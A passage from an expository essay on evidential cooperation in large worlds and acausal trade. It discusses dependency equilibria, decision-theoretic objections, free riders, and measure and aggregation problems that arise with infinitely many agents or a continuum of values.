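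He uses one from Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had thought of the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. A *dependency equilibrium* is a probability distribution *p* over the combined actions of all players. It describes what they believe, and they don't have to randomise. For every action *a<sub>i</sub>* that player *i* takes with positive probability, and every alternative *a<sub>i</sub>*′, it requires

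$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid a_i)\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid a_i')\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i})$$

Here *a<sub>−i</sub>* stands for the actions of all the other players. A player revises its probabilities for the others' actions with each action it considers, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the same probabilities would appear on both sides. We can't condition directly on an action with a probability of zero, so Spohn gives every action a small positive probability and lets the probabilities of the unwanted ones shrink towards zero.

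In Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. But in one dependency equilibrium, each player cooperates half of the time, and the probability that the other player cooperates is 75 percent if a player cooperates and 25 percent if they defect. Both actions then have an expected utility of 1.5. The difference of 50 percentage points equals the break-even value of *r* in the simple condition, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better for either player.

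Spohn proved for two players that any combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends this *folk theorem* to any number of players and to players who are unsure of one another's types. (Game theorists use the name for results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.)

In the proof for the twenty-player game, everyone believes that all will almost certainly give, but that there is a tiny chance that all will take. A player who takes must therefore conclude that the others take too, so taking has an expected value of $5, compared with $38 for giving. This remains true as the tiny chance shrinks further, so universal giving is a dependency equilibrium.

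The same beliefs support many other outcomes. If four players give and sixteen take, the givers get $6 each and the takers get $13 each. This is also a dependency equilibrium, because everyone does better than the $5 they would get if all took. So is the outcome in which everyone except Dennis gives. Requiring an equilibrium to treat players of the same type alike rules out both outcomes if all players have the same type, but the equilibrium may still require different contributions from different types. For Alice and Bob from the first section, the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the market outcome are all dependency equilibria, because each leaves both better off than no deal. Universal defection is also always an equilibrium.

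Some dependency equilibria are worse than any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each is convinced that the other will go to whichever concert they don't choose, neither has a reason to prefer one concert to the other. Going to different concerts is then a dependency equilibrium, even though both get nothing. Treutlein also shows that the Nash bargaining solution is still a dependency equilibrium when the disagreement point consists of threats, although it can then leave a player worse off than without any bargaining.

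Dependency equilibrium makes cooperation possible but doesn't select a deal. It also requires all players to have the same beliefs about how everyone's actions depend on one another. Treutlein considers this too restrictive unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings their beliefs into line, and ECL involves neither. His result does establish that correlation is essential, because if the players' actions are independent, every dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone works only for their own values.

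### Correlation without causation

Spohn expects readers to find his equilibrium causally absurd, because each player's choice seems to depend on the other's. He replies that two choices can be correlated through a common cause, such as earlier events that shaped how both players see their situation. Distant partners have no shared history of this kind. Treutlein suggests that their choices are connected logically instead, or that the similarity of their reasoning and situations counts as an abstract common cause.

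Causal decision theorists can accept that the correlation exists and still deny that it is a reason to act. They often point to cases where acting on a correlation seems foolish. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Oesterheld discusses, 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. A second study then finds a gene that causes both abscesses and a tendency to chew gum. Among carriers, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum lowers the risk in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to recommend giving it up.

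Oesterheld has two replies. First, a gene that influences a decision is quite different from another agent who works through the same reasoning, and some decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy. Second, even evidential decision theory may recommend chewing the gum. The gene presumably works by making people want to chew, so someone who gives up gum after reading the studies and applying a decision theory learns little about her genes from that choice, just as wet grass is no evidence of rain if we know the sprinkler was on.

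Causal decision theory recommends some cooperation of this kind. If someone is about to copy you and make you play against the copies, you should commit to cooperating beforehand, since this causes all the copies to cooperate. But nobody in a distant civilisation is a copy of your future self, so this doesn't extend to acausal trade across a large universe.

In 2021, MacAskill and colleagues made another argument, the *evidentialist's wager*, for people who are unsure which decision theory is right. If the evidential theory is correct, our decisions matter for an enormous number of agents, so even a small probability that it is correct may justify following it. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* discusses doubts of this kind.

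The wager is most persuasive for someone who finds both theories fairly plausible. Someone almost certain of the causal theory who accepted the wager would be letting a remote possibility determine their choice because its stakes are so large. The example of the blue balls is a reply to a different doubt, that one's influence on each stranger is small.

### Do agents correlate with those who want something else?

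DiGiovanni accepts an acausal decision theory for the sake of argument but still doubts that ECL should guide anyone's actions. He is mainly discussing humans and early AIs, though he thinks the point probably applies to advanced superintelligences too. If agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, a large population makes the expected result of cooperating worse. In Treutlein's example with two types, our cooperation makes like-minded agents 10 percent more likely to cooperate and the others only 1 percent. With a billion others, we expect to gain 10 million units from agents with different values and lose 50 million because like-minded agents stop working for our values.

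Oesterheld doubts that correlations are this narrow. An agent can use evidential decision theory, or almost any other way of making decisions, to pursue all kinds of values. But this shows only that agents with different values *can* reason alike. They may still find different arguments persuasive, or face such different options that it is unclear which of their actions correspond.

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* addresses the second difficulty by counting "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action. Two agents who can't offer similar kinds of help can then both decide to be more inclined to help other value systems. This makes it more plausible that the decisions of agents with different values are correlated, although the decision must still lead to worthwhile help.

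Agents can also allow for weak correlations by cooperating more selectively. With the figures of 10 and 1 percent and equally common value systems, cooperation is worthwhile if each sacrifice gives the other side more than ten times what the agent loses. Such opportunities may well exist where returns diminish steeply. Agents would then miss the smaller gains that equal weights would have secured.

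### Who decides how strong a correlation is?

It is also unclear what would make an estimate of *r* correct. Oesterheld notes that these correlations are degrees of belief and can't be read off observed frequencies. If two similar agents always cooperated, their decisions would show no correlation in the data.

Suppose Alice considers committing to cooperate but doesn't, because she expects Bob to respond badly. Bob expects that he would cooperate if she committed. Since she never commits, neither expectation is tested. Alice and Bob could be equally good at predicting everything that actually happens and still disagree about what would follow from actions that nobody takes. They might keep missing the same opportunity without learning that anything was wrong.

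Perhaps good reasoners converge anyway, because the methods that best predict real events also shape how they think about hypothetical ones. It is unclear how strong this tendency is. The disagreement may also matter less than it seems. If cooperation requires a correlation of only two in a billion, one agent can estimate the actual correlation at 1 percent and another at 5 percent, and both will cooperate. But comparing *r<sub>s</sub>* with *r<sub>o</sub>* doesn't become easier in a large population, so disagreements about their ratio can still prevent a deal.

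### Parties that benefit without contributing

Many agents will benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Oesterheld argues that these free riders don't affect our decision whether to cooperate, because it depends on how many agents' cooperation correlates with ours, not on how many agents will defect.

Agents who never cooperate still benefit when they share their values with agents who do. Suppose two value systems have 100 cooperators each, and each cooperator gives up one unit for its own values to produce two for the other's. Each value system gains a net 100 units. If another 900 agents hold the first set of values but never cooperate, they benefit from the help the second group was already giving, and the second group still gains 100.

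Free riders do reduce the gains from cooperation if cooperators devote resources to values that no cooperator holds. In Oesterheld's calculation with *k* beneficiaries, agents help only cooperators. If they instead chose beneficiaries from among all agents, and only 0.01 percent of agents cooperated, 9,999 out of every 10,000 acts of help would go to agents who give nothing back. With *k* = 1, helping would have to produce more than 10,000 times as much as working for oneself to be worthwhile. Cooperators therefore need some idea of which values other cooperators hold, not just which values are common.

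An individual free rider can do better than the cooperators. Suppose ten of the twenty players in Oesterheld's game are perfectly correlated and give, while the other ten follow causal decision theory and take. Each giver receives $18 and each taker $25. The givers can't gain by imitating the takers, because all ten would switch together and everyone would get $5.

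## What changes when the partners are infinitely many?

Armstrong's and Treutlein's models of acausal trade both have finitely many agents. Armstrong avoids infinite populations because it is unclear how to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a world. Treutlein worries less about infinite utilities than about a continuum of agents and values. A finite model might approximate a continuum well enough, but the continuum might lead to "qualitatively new problems".

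The bargaining problem can involve infinities in several ways. There might be infinitely many agents but only two value systems, in which case only the two systems' shares are uncertain. There might also be infinitely many value systems. The universe may also contain an infinite amount of whatever the agents want, with or without a deal.

### The same agents in a different order

In a finite population, a value system's share is the number of its supporters divided by the number of agents. If both numbers are infinite, the division has no definite result. We could instead list the agents one after another and see where the share settles as the list gets longer:

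$$\text{share of A} = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{\text{number of type A agents among the first } N}{N}$$

If the list runs A, B, A, B and so on, type A has a share of one half. But we can list the same agents as A, B, B, A, B, B and so on, by repeatedly taking the next unlisted A and then the next two unlisted Bs. Neither type runs out, and every agent still appears exactly once, but type A now has a share of one third. Other orders give any share we like. If we take one A, two Bs, four As, eight Bs and so on, type A's share never settles, swinging between about one third and two thirds.

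The deal depends on the shares. In the round example from the second section, with the shares as exponents in the Nash solution, all agents spend half of their resources on A's values if A's share is one half, but only about a quarter if it is one third. The partners therefore need a measure that doesn't come from the set of agents alone.

### Where a measure could come from

One way to define the shares is by spatial density. We count the agents of each type within some distance of a point and let the distance grow. In a universe that looks much the same everywhere on large scales, the starting point makes no difference, and an agent can learn something about the shares from its own surroundings.

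In a less uniform universe, the shape of the region can matter. Suppose agents are evenly spaced along a line, with all the As to the left of some point and all the Bs to the right. The As' share is one half if we extend the region equally far in both directions from that point, but one third if we extend it twice as far to the right as to the left. Separate universes are harder to handle because there may be no distance between them. In some cosmological theories, space keeps producing new regions at an exponential rate. If we count everything up to a certain moment, most regions are very young, and the shares depend on how we define the same moment in regions that cannot exchange signals. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

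Physics may supply a measure. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" broadly enough to include the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches. Quantum mechanics gives each branch a weight, which physicists use as a probability when they predict the results of experiments. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the old weight, so dividing branches more finely doesn't give anyone more influence. But it is debatable whether a civilisation in a branch of weight 0.1 should count for a ninth as much as one in a branch of weight 0.9, since both are equally real on this interpretation. Branch weights also don't help if a single branch contains infinitely many agents.

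The partners could also use a prior over worlds and agents' places within them. Its probabilities add up to one, so all shares are well defined without limits being taken. Agents need such probabilities for their decisions anyway, and Treutlein's version of the Nash solution already uses prior probabilities as exponents.

A prior can't treat infinitely many listed agents equally, because its probabilities must add up to one, and equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. Some agents must therefore count for more than others. Suppose agents of types A and B alternate in the list, starting with an A, and have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Type A then has a share of two thirds, just because an A comes first. If the probabilities instead fall by only 1 percent at each step, A's share is close to one half. One informal proposal gives more weight to agents that a shorter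 computer program can pick out. This avoids an arbitrary list, but the weights then depend on the programming language.

If the universe is roughly uniform, density seems the best choice, because almost any sensible way of drawing larger and larger regions leads to the same shares, and distant partners would have little left to coordinate on. If the universe isn't uniform, partners have to agree on a measure as well as a bargaining rule, and there is no obvious default.

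### A continuum of values

Suppose every civilisation builds one monument and cares about the average monument in the universe. Each has an ideal height *h*, and these heights are spread evenly between 0 and 100 metres. A civilisation with ideal height *h* assigns a utility of −(*x* − *h*)² to a monument of height *x*.

There are infinitely many types, and each has a share of exactly zero. As with the Aumann–Shapley value, only groups have any weight. For example, civilisations that want between 50 and 51 metres make up 1 percent of the population. The weighted sum becomes an integral, here with equal weights:

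$$\int_0^{100} -(x-h)^2\, \frac{dh}{100}$$

The integral is largest if everyone builds monuments of 50 metres. It would stay the same if all the civilisations that want exactly 37 metres wanted 90 instead.

This deal is good for everyone. Without it, each civilisation builds its own ideal monument, and type *h* gets an average utility of −(*h* − 50)² − 833, where 833 is the variance of the heights. Under the deal, all monuments have height 50, so the variance term disappears and every type gains 833. Even for civilisations that want no monuments, utility rises from −3,333 to −2,500.

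Treutlein's idea of approximating a continuum with a finite model works well here. If we sort the civilisations into ten groups and assume everyone in a group wants the height in the middle of its range, the best compromise is still 50 metres, and the calculated gain is 825.

A continuum of partners can remove an obstacle to a deal. In the finite Nash solution, a single party that dislikes everything the others might do can veto the deal. In a continuum, an isolated type contributes nothing to the integral, so a deal that maximises the integral can go ahead even if that type loses. But the deal then protects only groups that make up a positive share of the partners, and a cluster of similar objectors can still block it.

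The approximation works because civilisations that want nearly the same height also judge monuments in nearly the same way. If each instead valued only monuments of exactly its ideal height, no finite number of groups could represent the population, because even civilisations with nearly identical ideals would value none of the same monuments.

Such cases may resemble the example in the section on rare values, where a deal among *m* equally common value systems raised each party's average utility from 1/*m* to 1/√*m*. As *m* grows without limit, the deal multiplies each party's utility by an ever larger factor, but that utility still shrinks towards zero. Trade across a continuum of values is therefore promising if the values overlap, but may leave everyone with almost nothing if they don't.

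### Values that cancel out

Deals with agents who might have existed ran into the problem that opposite preferences can cancel. The problem may seem more pressing in an infinite universe, which might actually contain an agent with every possible utility function. If a measure *μ* gives every function *u* the same weight as its opposite −*u*, the integral is zero for every outcome *x*:

$$\int u(x)\, d\mu(u) = \frac{1}{2}\int \big[\,u(x) + (-u(x))\,\big]\, d\mu(u) = 0$$

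Changing the bargaining rule doesn't help, because whatever *u* gains, −*u* loses.

The main argument for a measure of this kind is that if we had no idea what distant agents want, we would have no more reason to expect them to have the utility function *u* than −*u*. But we do know something about potential partners. For example, Oesterheld's list of preconditions excludes agents who cannot help others or don't care about distant places. Beings who want their own kind to die out rarely develop far enough to help anybody. An infinite universe may well contain some of them, but this doesn't make them as common as beings who want to survive.

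This reply is limited because Oesterheld himself argues that agents can be good at achieving their goals whatever those goals are, so competence alone doesn't rule out −*u*. The imbalance has to come from the processes that produce agents, such as evolution. These plausibly favour some attitudes to survival, offspring and cooperation, but we can infer much less from them about whether most agents want distant galaxies to contain more green or less.

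Agents who disagree about green may agree about other things. Suppose two agents can each add a unit of green, remove one, or produce a unit of art. Both value a unit of art at 1, but a unit of green is worth 2 to one and −2 to the other. Without a deal, one adds green and the other removes it, and both end up with zero. Green cancels out in the sum of their utilities and art remains, so if both maximise this sum, they produce two units of art and each gets 2. The utilities cancel completely only if the agents disagree about everything.

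If opposing values almost cancel, the scale of the utilities becomes very important. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) describes two equally large groups, with 90 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second in favour of a policy. If everyone has a stake of 1, the net benefits are 0.8 for the first group and −0.4 for the second, a total of 0.4. But if the second group's stakes are three times as high, which nobody could detect from people's choices, the total is −0.4 and the policy should not go ahead.

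Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey therefore propose averaging choices instead of utilities. With equal weights, society would adopt the policy with 60 percent probability, the average of 90 and 30. This needs no common scale, but it would be a poor rule for acausal trade because distant agents already produce this mixture if they all do what they like best. In the example with green and art, half would add green, half would remove it, and both sides would miss the chance to produce art.

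### Harsanyi's theorem for infinite populations

*Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems* (Zhou, 1997) extends Harsanyi's theorem to more general populations. The value of the compromise is still a linear, non-negative function of everyone's utilities, but it needn't be an ordinary sum. Under further conditions, it is an integral.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey give a version for a continuum of individuals, numbered from 0 to 1. It assumes that utility functions change continuously from one individual to the next, and that there are two lotteries of which everybody prefers the same one. The compromise respects unanimity if and only if

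$$u^* = \kappa \int u_i\, d\lambda(i)$$

where *κ* is a positive constant and *λ* divides a total weight of 1 among the individuals. This requires some agreement about what is better, so it excludes populations that contain both *u* and −*u*.

The measure *λ* need not be related to how common different utility functions are. It could be spread evenly, or it could put all the weight on one individual in the continuum, who would then be a dictator. The theorem therefore leaves the weights as open as it did for Alice and Bob. It does not require partners to use a measure under which their values cancel, and it gives them no reason to prefer spatial density.

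*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* relaxes two more assumptions. The parties may be unable to compare some outcomes, and they may regard some goods as infinitely more valuable than others. For example, someone could find fame and love only roughly comparable and treat money as a tiebreaker between equal amounts of both. Their utilities are then lists of numbers, or more abstract objects, instead of single numbers. The main remaining assumption about preferences is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better.

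With infinitely many partners, a *linear map* replaces the finite sum. If we divide the population into two groups, the value for the whole is still the sum of the values for the two groups, and within a finite group we can still add up suitably scaled utilities. But the weights of the individuals are no longer enough to determine the map. One example is the long-run average of the utilities in the infinite list A, B, A, B, and so on. Raising one agent's utility by 1 doesn't change the average, so each individual has a weight of zero. Raising the utility of every type A agent by 1 increases the average by one half, even though their individual weights add up to zero.

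The long-run average also violates a stronger unanimity condition, which requires the compromise to improve whenever one agent gains and no one loses. Meeting this condition while treating everyone alike requires giving each agent the same positive weight. But if these weights are ordinary numbers, a gain of 1 for everybody has infinite value. One solution is to use *infinitesimal* weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number, and can add up to 1.

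If each partner's weight is infinitesimal, any non-infinitesimal chance of a gain for everybody, even one in a trillion, is better than a guaranteed gain of the same size for one partner. This violates the usual continuity axioms, which require that a small enough chance of a larger benefit not outweigh a guaranteed smaller one. Partners who accept those axioms therefore can't use infinitesimal weights.

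A full sum is possible again if each lottery gives only finitely many individuals any chance of existing. This condition would cover a choice among finitely many finite universes, but not an infinite population of partners.

### Infinite totals

Suppose infinitely many partners each produce 1 unit of what Alice values without a deal and 2 units with one. Her total is infinite either way, so the usual arithmetic gives her no reason to prefer the deal. If the universe contains infinite amounts of both something good and something bad, the difference between them is undefined.

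Alice could avoid this if her utility had an upper limit. But if every world contributes the same positive amount, infinitely many worlds add up to an infinite total. Her values would have to count some worlds less than others or have diminishing returns across the universe, and such diminishing returns violate additive separability.

A less drastic remedy is to compare the two outcomes one world at a time. If *x<sub>k</sub>* is what world *k* contributes with the deal and *y<sub>k</sub>* what it contributes without, we calculate the running total

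$$D_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (x_k - y_k)$$

and prefer the deal if this eventually stays above some positive number. In Alice's case, the running total is *N*, so the deal is clearly better. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed this sort of comparison in 1997 for places with a natural order, such as times or regions of space.

Comparing worlds in this way means giving up a strong form of impartiality. Suppose we number the worlds, and every second world is happy in one outcome but only every fourth world is happy in another. The first outcome seems better, because it adds happy worlds and takes none away. But both outcomes have infinitely many happy worlds and infinitely many unhappy ones, so renumbering the worlds can turn one outcome into the other. Anyone who thinks it doesn't matter which world has which utility must therefore call the outcomes equally good.

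In an infinite world, an ordinary act that helps a finite number of people leaves the average utility per world unchanged. Acausal influence can change that average. If an agent's decision correlates with decisions in 1 percent of all worlds, and each of those decisions brings 1 unit of utility, the average rises by 0.01. Oesterheld points out that superrationality is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "class action", in which an agent's choice affects an infinite amount of value even though each physical copy of the agent has only a finite effect. Oesterheld isn't sure whether this makes infinite ethics harder or is a step towards a solution. He expects a solution to preserve most conclusions of finite ethics, and Treutlein finds this plausible for his own model.

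In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues suggest a reason for this optimism. They conclude that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably accept a view that supports their wager on evidential decision theory.

Suppose cooperating costs 10 units here and goes along with a gain of 1 unit in each of infinitely many other worlds. If we add up the gains world by world, the running total eventually exceeds the cost, even if we multiply each gain by a one-in-a-billion probability that the evidential theory is correct. The wager therefore works for any finite cost and any positive probability. Anyone who finds this implausible may prefer to accept that some infinite worlds can't be compared.

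Having infinitely many partners may cause less trouble for the general case for cooperating than for the terms of a particular deal. Suppose a deal takes 1 unit from type A's values in every world with an agent of type A, and adds 2 units in every world with an agent of type B. If the worlds alternate between A and B, the running total for A's values goes −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, and rises by 1 with every pair. If we list the same worlds as A, A, A, B, A, A, A, B, and so on, the total falls by 1 with every group of four. Type A therefore benefits only if its share of the worlds is below two thirds, and the partners can't tell whether that is true until they have chosen a measure.
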